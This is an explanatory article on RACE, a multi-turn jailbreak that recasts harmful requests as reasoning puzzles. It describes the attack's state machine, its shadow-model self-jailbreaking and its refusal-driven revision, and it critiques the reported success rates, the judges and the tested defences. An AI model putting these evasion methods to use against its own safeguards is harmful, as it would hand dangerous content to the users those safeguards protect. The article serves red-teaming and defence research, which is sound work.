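# RACE: a multi-turn jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as reasoning tasks

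## What RACE is and how it is designed

RACE (Reasoning-Augmented Conversation) is an automated attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It recasts a request that a model would refuse as a reasoning problem and pursues the answer over a few turns of conversation. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present it in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* as a red-teaming method, an attack that researchers use to find a system's weaknesses.

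### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model trained only to predict text will answer harmful questions about as readily as harmless ones. Developers therefore add safety training, which rewards the model for refusing certain requests, and often put filters around the finished product. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it learned to refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats this as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the wording of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

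Many jailbreaks fit into one message. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests models against these single-turn attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven known techniques raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight openly downloadable models. The benchmark leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns, such as RACE.

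A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages, so no single message has to reveal the whole aim. A filter that checks one message at a time may therefore never receive the complete harmful request. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that later messages can also depend on earlier replies, which lets an attacker change course after a refusal. The literature has grown quickly, and Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 distinct multi-turn methods by August 2026 in *SoK*, a systematic review.

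RACE also draws on the development of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, such as OpenAI o1 or DeepSeek R1. The target does not have to be a reasoning model, because ordinary chat models can also follow a chain of deductions. Ying and colleagues tried RACE on both types.

The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. Early studies counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. Most researchers now use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and the choice of judge can affect the measured rate considerably. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judging methods on the same human-labelled responses. On 330 responses without outright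 refusals, the JailbreakBench benchmark's method had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures according to human annotators. Such errors inflate the attack success rate. Studies also differ in their turn limits, stopping rules and model versions. For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* does not compare published rates directly.

The RACE paper repeatedly uses two collections of test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. *EnJa* (2024), a paper on another jailbreak, gives the number as 520 and notes that many of them repeat one another, which is why Patrick Chao and colleagues picked out 50 representative ones. The RACE experiments use this subset, so each request accounts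 for two percentage points of the success rate. They also use the 400 text behaviours from *HarmBench* (2024), which has 510 behaviours in total. Its seven categories include cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violation.

### The problem and the threat model

Earlier multi-turn attacks typically opened with harmless talk and made each message somewhat more harmful than the last. Ying and colleagues saw two ways for this to fail. The conversation may drift from its original aim, so that the model answers every message but never produces what the attacker wanted, which they call "benign semantic drift". Or the conversation may keep to its aim, and the model refuses. Reducing either risk increases the other, because a message that stays close to the harmful aim is also easier for a safety-trained model to recognise.

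RACE's way out is to give the model a problem to solve in place of a request to grant. The attack sets up the problem so that a complete solution contains the harmful material. In the description by Li and colleagues, a harmful conclusion emerges from a chain of reasoning that looks benign. (That description is not fully independent, since Siyuan Liang and Dacheng Tao are co-authors of both papers.)

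RACE is a black-box attack, meaning the attacker can send text to the target model and read its replies but has no access to its weights or internal signals. Each new message can depend on all the earlier exchanges.

Unusually, RACE runs the same model in two roles. One instance, the shadow model, writes the attacker's messages, and another, the target model, answers them. Ying and colleagues call this "self-jailbreaking". The attacker doesn't need a second model with its safeguards removed, because ordinary access to the target is enough to run both sides of the conversation. The shadow model is also more capable when the target is, since they are the same model.

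According to the RACE paper, a safety-trained model will help attack itself because each of the two roles it plays looks legitimate on its own, and only their combination produces the attack. The target model receives a problem and works on it. The shadow model drafts and sharpens questions, which is ordinary editorial work, and the paper reports that it does so without explicitly recognising the harmful intent.

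This explanation is more convincing for the target than for the shadow model. In the paper's notation, the shadow model receives the original harmful request both when it drafts a candidate message and when it rates how closely the candidate matches that request, so the aim is not hidden from it. The design therefore seems to rest on the narrower assumption that models refuse less often when asked to write questions about a harmful subject than when asked to answer them. That may well be true, but Ying and colleagues report no refusal rate for the shadow model.

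### The attack state machine

RACE uses an "attack state machine" to keep a conversation moving towards its aim. A finite state machine, a standard device in computer science, has a finite set of states, a set of possible inputs, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, a starting state, and a set of final states. In RACE, the states are stages of the conversation and the inputs are the messages the shadow model might send. The starting state is a conversation with no history, and the two final states are success and failure.

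After each message, four rules determine what happens:

- If the target model has produced the requested content, the attack ends in success.
- If it has not, but it answered the message, the conversation advances to the next state.
- If the target model refused the message, the conversation stays in its current state.
- If the conversation passes the turn limit without success, the attack ends in failure.

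The default limit is three turns, but it is not entirely clear how refused messages count towards it. Ying and colleagues report an average of 3.6 messages per attack, so at least some retries after a refusal probably do not use up a turn.

RACE's state machine is looser than the textbook definition the paper cites, in which the current state and the input together fix the next state. In RACE, the same message can draw an answer on one occasion and a refusal on another, so the next state also depends on the target's reply and on how that reply is judged. Li and colleagues make this step explicit in their general scheme for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a judge scores the output after every turn and the attack stops at the first score that reaches a threshold. The RACE paper describes a judge model for scoring its experiments but does not specify what decides between the rules during an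 attack. The state machine is best read as a control loop around the conversation, not as a claim about what happens inside the target model.

### What the three modules do

Within this loop, three modules decide what the shadow model sends. Each addresses a particular way a conversation can fail, and removing any one of them lowered the success rate in the paper's tests.

Gain-guided exploration is meant to keep the conversation from drifting off the subject. Before each turn, the shadow model drafts several candidate messages, and the module keeps the one with the best combined score for closeness to the original aim and expected new information.

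The chosen candidate then passes to self-play, which tries to anticipate refusals. Another instance of the shadow model stands in for the target, and the shadow model adjusts its message according to the stand-in's responses. RACE treats this as a game with a payoff of 1 if the simulated reply is not a refusal and 0 if it is. The expected payoff of a message is then the probability that the stand-in does not refuse it, and the module looks for the message with the highest probability. The payoff does not depend on how useful the reply is, so an evasive or empty reply earns the same 1 as a full answer. Self-play can therefore help a message get through, but the exploration step before it has to keep the conversation on its subject.

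Ying and colleagues point out that the rehearsal is informative because the stand-in and the target are the same model. This is the main technical reason for the two-role design. The forecast should therefore be less reliable if a company runs extra filters around the deployed model that do not act on the rehearsal in the same way.

Replies vary, and the target model refuses some messages even after rehearsal. When the conversation fails to advance, the rejection feedback module starts. The shadow model reviews the earlier exchanges, the refused message and the reply, infers why the attempt failed, and writes a revised message. This matters for defenders because a refusal does not end the attack. The conversation remains open, and the shadow model can use the refusal to improve its next attempt.

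### Information gain, as defined and as computed

Gain-guided exploration takes its name from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty. If a model gives a response *r* with probability *p(r)*, the entropy of its response is

H(r) = −Σ p(r) log p(r),

with the sum running over all possible responses. Entropy is zero when one response is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more responses. Information gain is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something new.

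Ying and colleagues apply this to a conversation. Let *C* be the conversation so far, *q* a candidate message, and *r* the target's response to the original harmful request. They define the gain from the candidate as

IG(C, q) = H(r | C) − H(r | C, q).

The first term is the uncertainty about the response given the conversation so far. The second is the uncertainty that remains after adding the candidate message. By this definition, the best candidate removes the most uncertainty.

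RACE never computes this quantity. To do so, it would need the probability of every possible response after every possible conversation, and the authors acknowledge that this is impractical. An appendix gives the replacement. The shadow model rates each candidate from 0 to 9 for its relevance to the original request *Q*, rates it again from 0 to 9 for the new information it would add to the conversation, and the system multiplies the two numbers:

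score(q) = relevance(q, Q) × new information(q, C).

The result lies between 0 and 81, and the candidate with the highest score goes forward.

The paper describes this as an approximation of information gain that uses the language model as a probability estimator. But the shadow model gives two ratings on a ten-point scale, not probabilities, and nothing in the procedure connects those ratings to bits, the unit of entropy. The ranking depends on the choice of scale and on the decision to multiply the ratings. For example, a candidate rated 8 and 3 scores 24 and ranks below one rated 5 and 5, which scores 25, but adding the ratings would reverse the order. The shadow model also has to predict how much new information the target's reply will provide, because it gives that rating before the target replies.

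A deeper mismatch is that the paper's definition of gain can count an attacker's progress as a loss. Suppose the target is certain to refuse the original request, and its possible responses are classed only as refusal or compliance. The entropy is zero. Now suppose a candidate message would make the target comply half the time. That is great progress for the attacker, but the entropy has risen to one bit, so the gain is minus one. Taken literally, the formula would rule out the message, while the product of ratings, which can never be negative, would probably favour it.

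So the score is a sensible heuristic, which may work well without measuring what its name suggests. Because the two ratings are multiplied, a zero on either rules a candidate out, which is a reasonable guard against both irrelevance and repetition. The authors also concede that the selection is short-sighted, because it picks the best message for the present turn and cannot plan a weaker message now for the sake of a later one. The entropy equations do not give a theoretical reason to expect RACE to succeed, so that case has to rest on the experiments.

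### Publication, limitations and ethics

The group posted RACE as a preprint in February 2025 and released its code. The peer-reviewed version appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a large conference on language processing. That version compares RACE with six other attacks, two more than the preprint. The ten authors come from Beihang University, Nanyang Technological University and 360 AI Security Lab, where they ran the experiments.

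The paper's short statement of limitations lists plans for further work: reducing the number of interactions without lowering the success rate, developing countermeasures that adapt to reasoning-based attacks, and extending the framework to other manipulations of a model's reasoning. It does not address the reliability of the judge model or the small size of the AdvBench subset, which matter more to a reader deciding how far to trust the results.

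In their ethics statement, Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the research could help attackers as well as defenders. They say their main goal is to improve safety, oppose malicious use, and say they left out explicitly harmful outputs. The statement does not mention notifying the developers of the attacked models in advance, and the appendices include attack prompts and an example conversation. By contrast, Maple and colleagues share the exact prompts, reusable templates and code for the MLCommons benchmark only with authorised reviewers. They argue that publishing this material makes misuse easier and lets developers train a model to pass the test without making it more robust.

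## The attack experiments and what they measured

Ying and colleagues tested RACE on ten language models, though they write that there were nine. Seven are conventional chat models, of which four are small enough to download and run on modest hardware and three are commercial products from Google and OpenAI. The other three are reasoning models. The researchers tested the conventional models on both the AdvBench subset and HarmBench, but tested the reasoning models only on the AdvBench subset. The results describe an earlier generation of models, since all ten date from 2023 to early 2025.

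### Success rates

In the table, "no attack" means that the researchers sent the harmful request as written.

| Model | AdvBench subset, no attack | AdvBench subset, RACE | HarmBench, no attack | HarmBench, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 84.0% | 13.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 14.8% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 10.0% | 100.0% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% | 80.0% | 8.5% | 53.0% |
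| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 88.0% | 9.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 86.0% | 9.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 94.0% | 5.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.0% | 76.0% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI o1 | 2.0% | 82.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.0% | 92.0% | not tested | not tested |

On the conventional models, RACE raised the average success rate from 2.6% to 89.7% on the AdvBench subset and from 12.2% to 64.7% on HarmBench. Ying and colleagues attribute the lower HarmBench rates to its more varied and complex tasks. Without an attack, however, every conventional model complied with a larger share of HarmBench than of AdvBench. HarmBench seems to contain both more requests that these models answer readily and more that RACE fails to get answered, so the AdvBench figures alone would overstate how broadly the attack works.

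Some of the paper's summary figures differ slightly from its individual results, which are more reliable. Ying and colleagues report an AdvBench average of 91.1% for the seven conventional models, but the individual results average 89.7%. Their preprint correctly gave 91.3% for six models, and adding Llama 3 at 80% should have lowered the average more than it did. The abstract's "up to 96%" refers to the rise on Qwen2, from 0% to 96%. The introduction gives 96% as the highest rate reached, although GLM-4 reached 100%. The average of 83.3% for the three reasoning models is correct.

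### Sampling error and repeated attempts

Fifty requests make a small sample. The 82% for o1 stands for 41 successes, and a slightly different set of requests could have given a noticeably different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying rates that fit the result. For a success rate *p* on *n* requests, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

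where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 50, it runs from about 69% to 90%. The same formula gives 63% to 86% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 81% to 97% for DeepSeek R1. The ranges for o1 and DeepSeek R1 overlap, so the ten-point difference between them may be chance. HarmBench gives tighter estimates because it is eight times as large. The 62.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro has an interval of about 58% to 67%.

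*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that holds for large samples, and it usually understates the uncertainty on small ones. In the extreme case of GLM-4's 50 successes out of 50, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

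Ying and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Even the Wilson interval assumes that the requests are a random sample and that the judge labelled every response correctly, but Chao and colleagues picked the requests by hand and the judge can err.

The no-attack rate is also an uneven baseline, because RACE gets several chances at each request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that repetition alone can raise the success rate. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 unchanged AdvBench requests, selected in the same way as RACE's. The success rate was 0% with one response per request and 50% with 100, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

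If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. RACE averages 3.6 queries per attack. A request that a model answers 2% of the time would succeed within four attempts only about 8% of the time, so repetition cannot explain RACE's results on GPT-4 or o1.

The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is less clear because the model complied with 20% of the requests without any attack. If every request had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of four attempts would succeed 59% of the time, not far below RACE's 76%. If the model always answered the same ten requests and refused the rest, repeating them would add nothing. Ying and colleagues could have distinguished between these possibilities by sending each plain request several times, but they report no such test.

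The paper also does not specify whether the 3.6 queries include the shadow model's own work. They almost certainly do not, because drafting, rating and rehearsing messages would take more than 3.6 calls within the first turn or two. The reported average of 1,280 tokens (the word fragments that models process) probably leaves out much of this work too. An attack therefore takes more queries and tokens than the published figures suggest, though still a modest number.

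### What the judge counted as a success

All these rates depend on a judge model, which Ying and colleagues do not name. In the preprint, they instructed it to decide whether a response contained unsafe content, in categories such as violence, illegal activities and misinformation. The EMNLP version adds that the unsafe content must be relevant to the query. This is an improvement because, under the earlier wording, unsafe remarks on an unrelated subject would have counted.

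The RACE rates reported in both versions are identical, including all twelve for the six conventional models they share, although the stricter wording should have turned at least a few successes into failures. Either the added condition made no difference to any of these rates, or the group did not score the responses again. The paper does not mention the change in wording.

It is also unclear which query the judge received. The judge's instructions have slots for one query and one response, but Ying and colleagues use "query" for both the original harmful request and the shadow model's messages. If the judge saw the disguised message, a response could be relevant to the puzzle without answering the original request.

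Neither wording covers whether the answer is accurate, complete or usable. The list of unsafe content includes misinformation, so a judge that followed the instructions literally could count an answer as unsafe because it was false.

In the paper's example of a successful attack on GPT-4o, the conversation starts from a mathematical problem about a weapon, and by the third turn the model is listing steps. Most of the steps in the published excerpt are generic actions that would fit the assembly of almost any device. The full response may have contained worse, since the paper omits explicitly harmful output. The excerpt would satisfy the judge's criterion, but readers can learn little from it about how much the model revealed.

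Human judgments suggest that this gap between "unsafe" and "useful" can be wide. Mu compared judging methods on 330 responses without refusals, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained in *JailMeter* by running eight jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini. They counted a response as a success only if the model had understood the intent and given a complete, clear and on-topic answer. Only 73 responses (22%) passed. The eight attacks include Crescendo, another multi-turn jailbreak, but not RACE.

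Mu found that judges that give one overall verdict, as RACE's does, agreed less with these human labels than judges that grade an answer in parts. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect responses from successful ones, and finds that language models overestimate success when they have no reference answer. *GuidedBench* (2025) sets out what a successful answer to each question must contain. The best attack reached only about 30% on it, although some methods were claimed to exceed 90% on earlier benchmarks.

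None of this shows how much to adjust RACE's results. A stricter judge might lower its 82% success rate on o1 a little or a lot, depending on what the responses contained. The safest reading is that RACE usually got these models to say something unsafe on the subject, but that it is unknown how often they fully answered the original request.

### Whether jailbroken answers are useful

Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise that most judges lack, whether they are people or models. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They took questions with known answers in mathematics and biology, made models refuse them, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. Because the questions were harmless, the researchers could simply mark the answers right or wrong. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that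 is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers that a jailbreak obtains, separately from how often it obtains them.

The tax, or the share of accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92% across eight jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94 of every 100 school mathematics problems in the test, and a 92% tax would reduce that to about eight. The worst losses came from methods that have a language model rewrite the request, while some methods that leave the question intact reduced accuracy only slightly. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how good the resulting answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two methods got past the safeguards in over 99% of cases, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

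RACE rewrites the request more heavily than most methods, so it might be expected to reduce the model's performance substantially. But the loss also seems to depend on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think at maximum length.

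This conflicts with the earlier study, in which larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones. The two studies used different attacks and different models. Part of the trend arises because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Their result is the better guide to recent models, but it covers only one developer's models.

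Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on tasks that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set of questions and 12.0% on the least demanding. They call this pattern suggestive because it comes from only five sets. They propose, but did not test, that a complicated jailbreak competes with the task for the model's capacity to reason. If they are right, disguising a request as a puzzle could weaken the answer. However, all 28 jailbreaks were fixed templates, while RACE writes new messages for each attack and can ask for more detail in later turns, which might recover some of the loss.

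The models in the RACE experiments are closer in age to those that Nikolić and colleagues tested, so some of the attacks counted as successes may well have produced poor answers. This is little reassurance about newer models, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's abilities when they argue that it is safe to release.

### Whether RACE exploits reasoning

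Ying and colleagues argue that RACE works by turning a model's reasoning ability against its safety training, which might make stronger reasoners easier targets. On the same 50 requests, however, RACE had a lower average success rate on the three reasoning models (83.3%) than on the seven conventional ones (89.7%). This result does not support their explanation, but it does not refute it either, because OpenAI trained o1 to reason about its safety policies before answering, which could offset a greater weakness to puzzles.

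The paper also suggests that advanced reasoning can itself increase risk, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking complied with 10 of the 50 plain requests (20%) and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with one (2%). But these two models differ in more than their reasoning, and OpenAI o1, also a reasoning model, complied with only one request.

A second test varied the type of puzzle. On Gemma 2, Qwen2 and GLM-4, Ying and colleagues compared four kinds of reasoning task:

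| Type of task | Gemma 2 | Qwen2 | GLM-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84% | 96% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Mathematical | 86% | 98% | 84% | 89.3% |
| Causal | 78% | 90% | 90% | 86.0% |
| Symbolic | 80% | 90% | 86% | 85.3% |

All four types of reasoning task worked, so the attack does not depend on any one type. Their ranking is less certain, because mathematical tasks did slightly better than common-sense tasks on two of the three models, and common-sense tasks rank first only because of their results on GLM-4. The success rates for common-sense tasks are identical to RACE's main results on these models, which suggests that the main experiments used common-sense tasks, though the paper does not say so.

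Ying and colleagues suggest that common-sense tasks worked best because they rely on general knowledge and intuition, while the other types require precise chains of deduction. This explanation is in tension with the claim that RACE exploits strong reasoning. If the least demanding puzzles work best, the puzzle may matter mainly because it makes a harmful subject look like an exercise, and the deductions may contribute little.

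Besides counting successes, Ying and colleagues had a judge rate how harmful the responses were, and called the result the harmful response index. The judge's scale runs from 0 to 10, but the published values go up to 96. They do not explain the conversion, though multiplying an average rating by ten would account for it. On the three models, the index was 12 to 15 after one turn, 70 to 84 after three, and 76 to 96 after five.

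A single message with a reasoning disguise obtained little harmful content, and most of it came from the follow-up. The authors describe two stages, in which the model first reveals something while solving the problem and the shadow model then presses for more detail. Pressing for detail is common in multi-turn jailbreaks and doesn't require a puzzle. In the published GPT-4o example, the conversation is mostly no longer about mathematics by the time the model lists its steps.

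The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, covered RACE's three modules:

| Version | Gemma 2 | Qwen2 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| Without gain-guided exploration | 74% | 84% | 86% |
| Without self-play | 78% | 90% | 92% |
| Without rejection feedback | 72% | 86% | 92% |

Removing any one module lowered the success rate on every model by 6 to 14 percentage points, or three to seven requests. Any one of these differences could be chance, but the modules probably help, since all nine were drops. Removing exploration lowered the success rate most on average, and removing self-play lowered it least. RACE still succeeded in 72% to 92% of cases with a module missing, so most of its success must come from something that every version shared, or from modules that can largely replace one another. Ying and colleagues did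 not remove two or three modules at once, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Every version used the reasoning disguise, a multi-turn conversation, and the target model to write the attack. No experiment removed the disguise while keeping the modules. In such a test, the shadow model would still draft, rate, rehearse and revise its messages, with the same turn limit and judge, but would write them as ordinary conversation. A large drop in the success rate would be good evidence that the disguise matters, while a small drop would mean that RACE is mainly an efficient way to search for messages that the target will answer.

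*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison by swapping one component of a multi-turn attack at a time under fixed budgets and judges, but RACE is not among the five attacks it tests. The nearest substitute in the RACE paper is its comparison with rival methods. One multi-turn attack that does not rely on reasoning puzzles came within two to eight percentage points of RACE on all three reasoning models, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure what the disguise adds.

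## The defence experiments and later defences

Ying and colleagues also tested whether existing protections stop RACE. They found a lack of test-time defences, which protect a model in use without retraining it, for multi-turn attacks, so they adapted four that other groups had designed for single messages. They ran these on six of the seven conventional models, leaving out Llama 3.

### How the four defences work

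Self-Reminder places the user's message between two instructions telling the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 58 jailbreak prompts, each combined with ten harmful instructions. The average attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety training, it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder helps only if training has already given the model the relevant values.

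In-context demonstrations, or ICD, put one or two examples of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's message. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so the examples make another refusal more likely. An attack called GCG appends a computer-optimised string of odd characters to a harmful request. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ICD cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 21% to 0%.

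*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that changing a small share of the characters in such strings usually stops them from working. The defence therefore makes several copies of the incoming message and randomly inserts or replaces characters in each one. The model answers every copy, and a check classes each answer as harmful or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers from the majority class.

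This brought GCG's success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. It roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. SmoothLLM also multiplies the number of model calls, and altering the text makes answers to harmless requests worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

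*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also sends altered copies of a message, but uses them to detect an attack. The assumption is that small changes will disrupt an attack more than an ordinary question, so the answers to the copies of an attack should differ more from one another. The eight ways of altering text include deleting characters, swapping in synonyms, and translating the message into another language and back.

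To compare the answers, JailGuard converts each one into a vector and calculates its similarity to all the others. It rescales the similarities for answer *i* so that they add up to one, which gives a distribution *Qᵢ*, and measures how far two such distributions differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(i, j) = Σ Qᵢ(x) log(Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x)).

JailGuard treats the original message as an attack if any pair exceeds a set threshold (0.02 for text on GPT-3.5) or if the model refuses every copy. Its best accuracy on text was 86%, and it wrongly flagged just under 20% of harmless inputs.

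### Results against RACE

Without a defence, RACE succeeded against these six models on about 91% of the AdvBench subset and 67% of HarmBench. The table gives averages over the six models, with reductions in percentage points.

| Defence | AdvBench subset, success rate | Reduction | HarmBench, success rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 71.0% | 20.3 | 50.5% | 16.1 |
| JailGuard | 78.0% | 13.3 | 55.3% | 11.4 |
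| SmoothLLM | 81.7% | 9.7 | 58.1% | 8.6 |
| ICD | 86.3% | 5.0 | 64.2% | 2.5 |

Self-Reminder was the most effective of the four defences on every model in the AdvBench tests, and on all but one in the HarmBench tests. The text of the RACE paper gives Self-Reminder's average reduction as 17.6 points, but the individual results average 18.2. The largest drop on either benchmark was on GPT-4o, where RACE's success on the AdvBench subset fell from 94% to 68%.

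Even so, RACE still succeeded more than half the time in most of the tests with Self-Reminder. On GPT-4, the defence removed about a quarter of RACE's successes on the AdvBench subset, whereas it removed about three quarters of jailbreak successes in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The two groups used different requests and probably different versions of GPT-4, but the gap is large. Many of the older jailbreak prompts openly told the model to ignore its rules, and a reminder of those rules directly counters that instruction. RACE instead presents a problem that the model may not connect with the rules.

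ICD had little effect. A likely reason is that the example in Ying and colleagues' version is a blunt request for help with hacking, which looks nothing like RACE's messages. They attribute the result to RACE's ability to adapt its messages, but RACE adapts in the same way under all four defences, so this cannot explain why ICD did worst.

The theory behind ICD points the same way. Wei and colleagues treat a model's responses as a mixture of harmful and safe behaviour,

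P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S,

where *λ* is the weight on the harmful part. Each example of a refusal shifts weight towards the safe part, and they prove that, under their assumptions, a few examples can bring the model's risk close to that of *P_S* alone. The guarantee is only as good as *P_S*. If a model behaving in its safe way would still solve a disguised problem, because it takes the problem for an exercise, further examples of refusals leave that risk in place.

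The RACE paper does not report how often the four defences made the models refuse harmless requests. The omission matters most for Self-Reminder. Xie and colleagues found that it barely changed ChatGPT's results on a set of standard language tasks, but those tasks don't include harmless questions on sensitive subjects. A later defence paper, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), tested a multi-turn version of Self-Reminder on Llama 3.1 8B. The defence lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 44.0%. It also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered from 93.0% to 61.1%, so some of the protection came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

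### The missing steps in SmoothLLM and JailGuard

An appendix to the RACE paper describes how the researchers adapted each defence. Their versions of Self-Reminder and ICD stay close to the originals and add the reminder or the example to every message. For SmoothLLM, they applied one of three random alterations to the shadow model's messages before sending them to the target. They did the same for JailGuard, with one of eight alterations. The appendix does not mention making multiple copies of a message, taking a vote or comparing answers.

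Those steps are essential to both defences. Robey and colleagues say that combining answers is central to SmoothLLM and warn that a single altered prompt may not stop an attack. Without the comparison, JailGuard has no way to detect an attack. Unless the experiments included steps that the appendix leaves out, both tests measured how well RACE works after changes to its wording.

It doesn't follow that the complete defences would have stopped RACE. Suppose each altered copy of a message has an independent chance *s* of drawing a harmful answer. With ten copies, SmoothLLM's majority vote returns a harmful answer if at least six copies draw one, which happens with probability

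Σ C(10, k) sᵏ(1 − s)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10.

The vote lowers the risk from 40% to 17% if *s* is 0.4, but raises it from 80% to 97% if *s* is 0.8, because the few safe answers are outvoted. A stricter rule, under which one safe answer out of ten is enough, would lower the 80% risk to 11%. The effect of omitting the vote therefore depends on the threshold and on how often a single altered message still works. That frequency cannot be taken from RACE's success rates under the simplified defence, which are measured over whole conversations.

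SmoothLLM's vote also applies to one message at a time. RACE's early messages may get harmless-looking answers to every copy, so SmoothLLM would let them through.

JailGuard's effect on RACE is harder to predict. RACE's messages are in ordinary language, so small changes to them may barely alter the model's answers, which would keep the divergence low. But if the model is close to refusing a message, it could answer some altered copies and refuse others, which is the pattern JailGuard detects. RACE would probably treat a blocked message as a refusal and write a new one, which would also have to get past JailGuard.

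Ying and colleagues conclude that RACE is considerably robust against all four defences. Their results support this for Self-Reminder and ICD. The results for the other two defences show that altering the wording of RACE's messages seldom stops the attack, which is consistent with SmoothLLM's weaker results against PAIR.

### Filters and reasoning models

All four defences act on the user's message or on the model's responses to altered versions of it. The researchers did not test a classifier, which is a separate model that labels messages or answers as safe or unsafe, or a monitor that reads the whole conversation. They also did not test any defences on the three reasoning models, although the paper presents RACE as an attack on reasoning.

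The most important defence missing from the experiments is a filter on the model's answers. RACE disguises the request, but an attack counted as a success only if the judge model recognised unsafe content in the answer. A filter as good as that judge, applied before the answer reached the user, would have caught most or all of the counted successes. The attacker could then try to disguise the answers as well, and such a strict filter might block many harmless answers. But nothing in the experiments suggests that RACE would get past it easily.

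The evidence on Meta's Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, is discouraging. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, a multi-turn version lowered the average success rate of seven attacks only from 74.9% to 55.1%. In *Capability-Routed Guard*, Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on Gemini 2.5 Pro against five attacks that manipulate a model's reasoning. It cut the success rate of one attack, which hides requests in detailed fiction, from 97% to 12%, but left two others at 98% and 100%. Llama Guard 3 is openly available, and companies can protect their commercial products with stronger classifiers, so these results are weak evidence of how RACE would fare against those classifiers.

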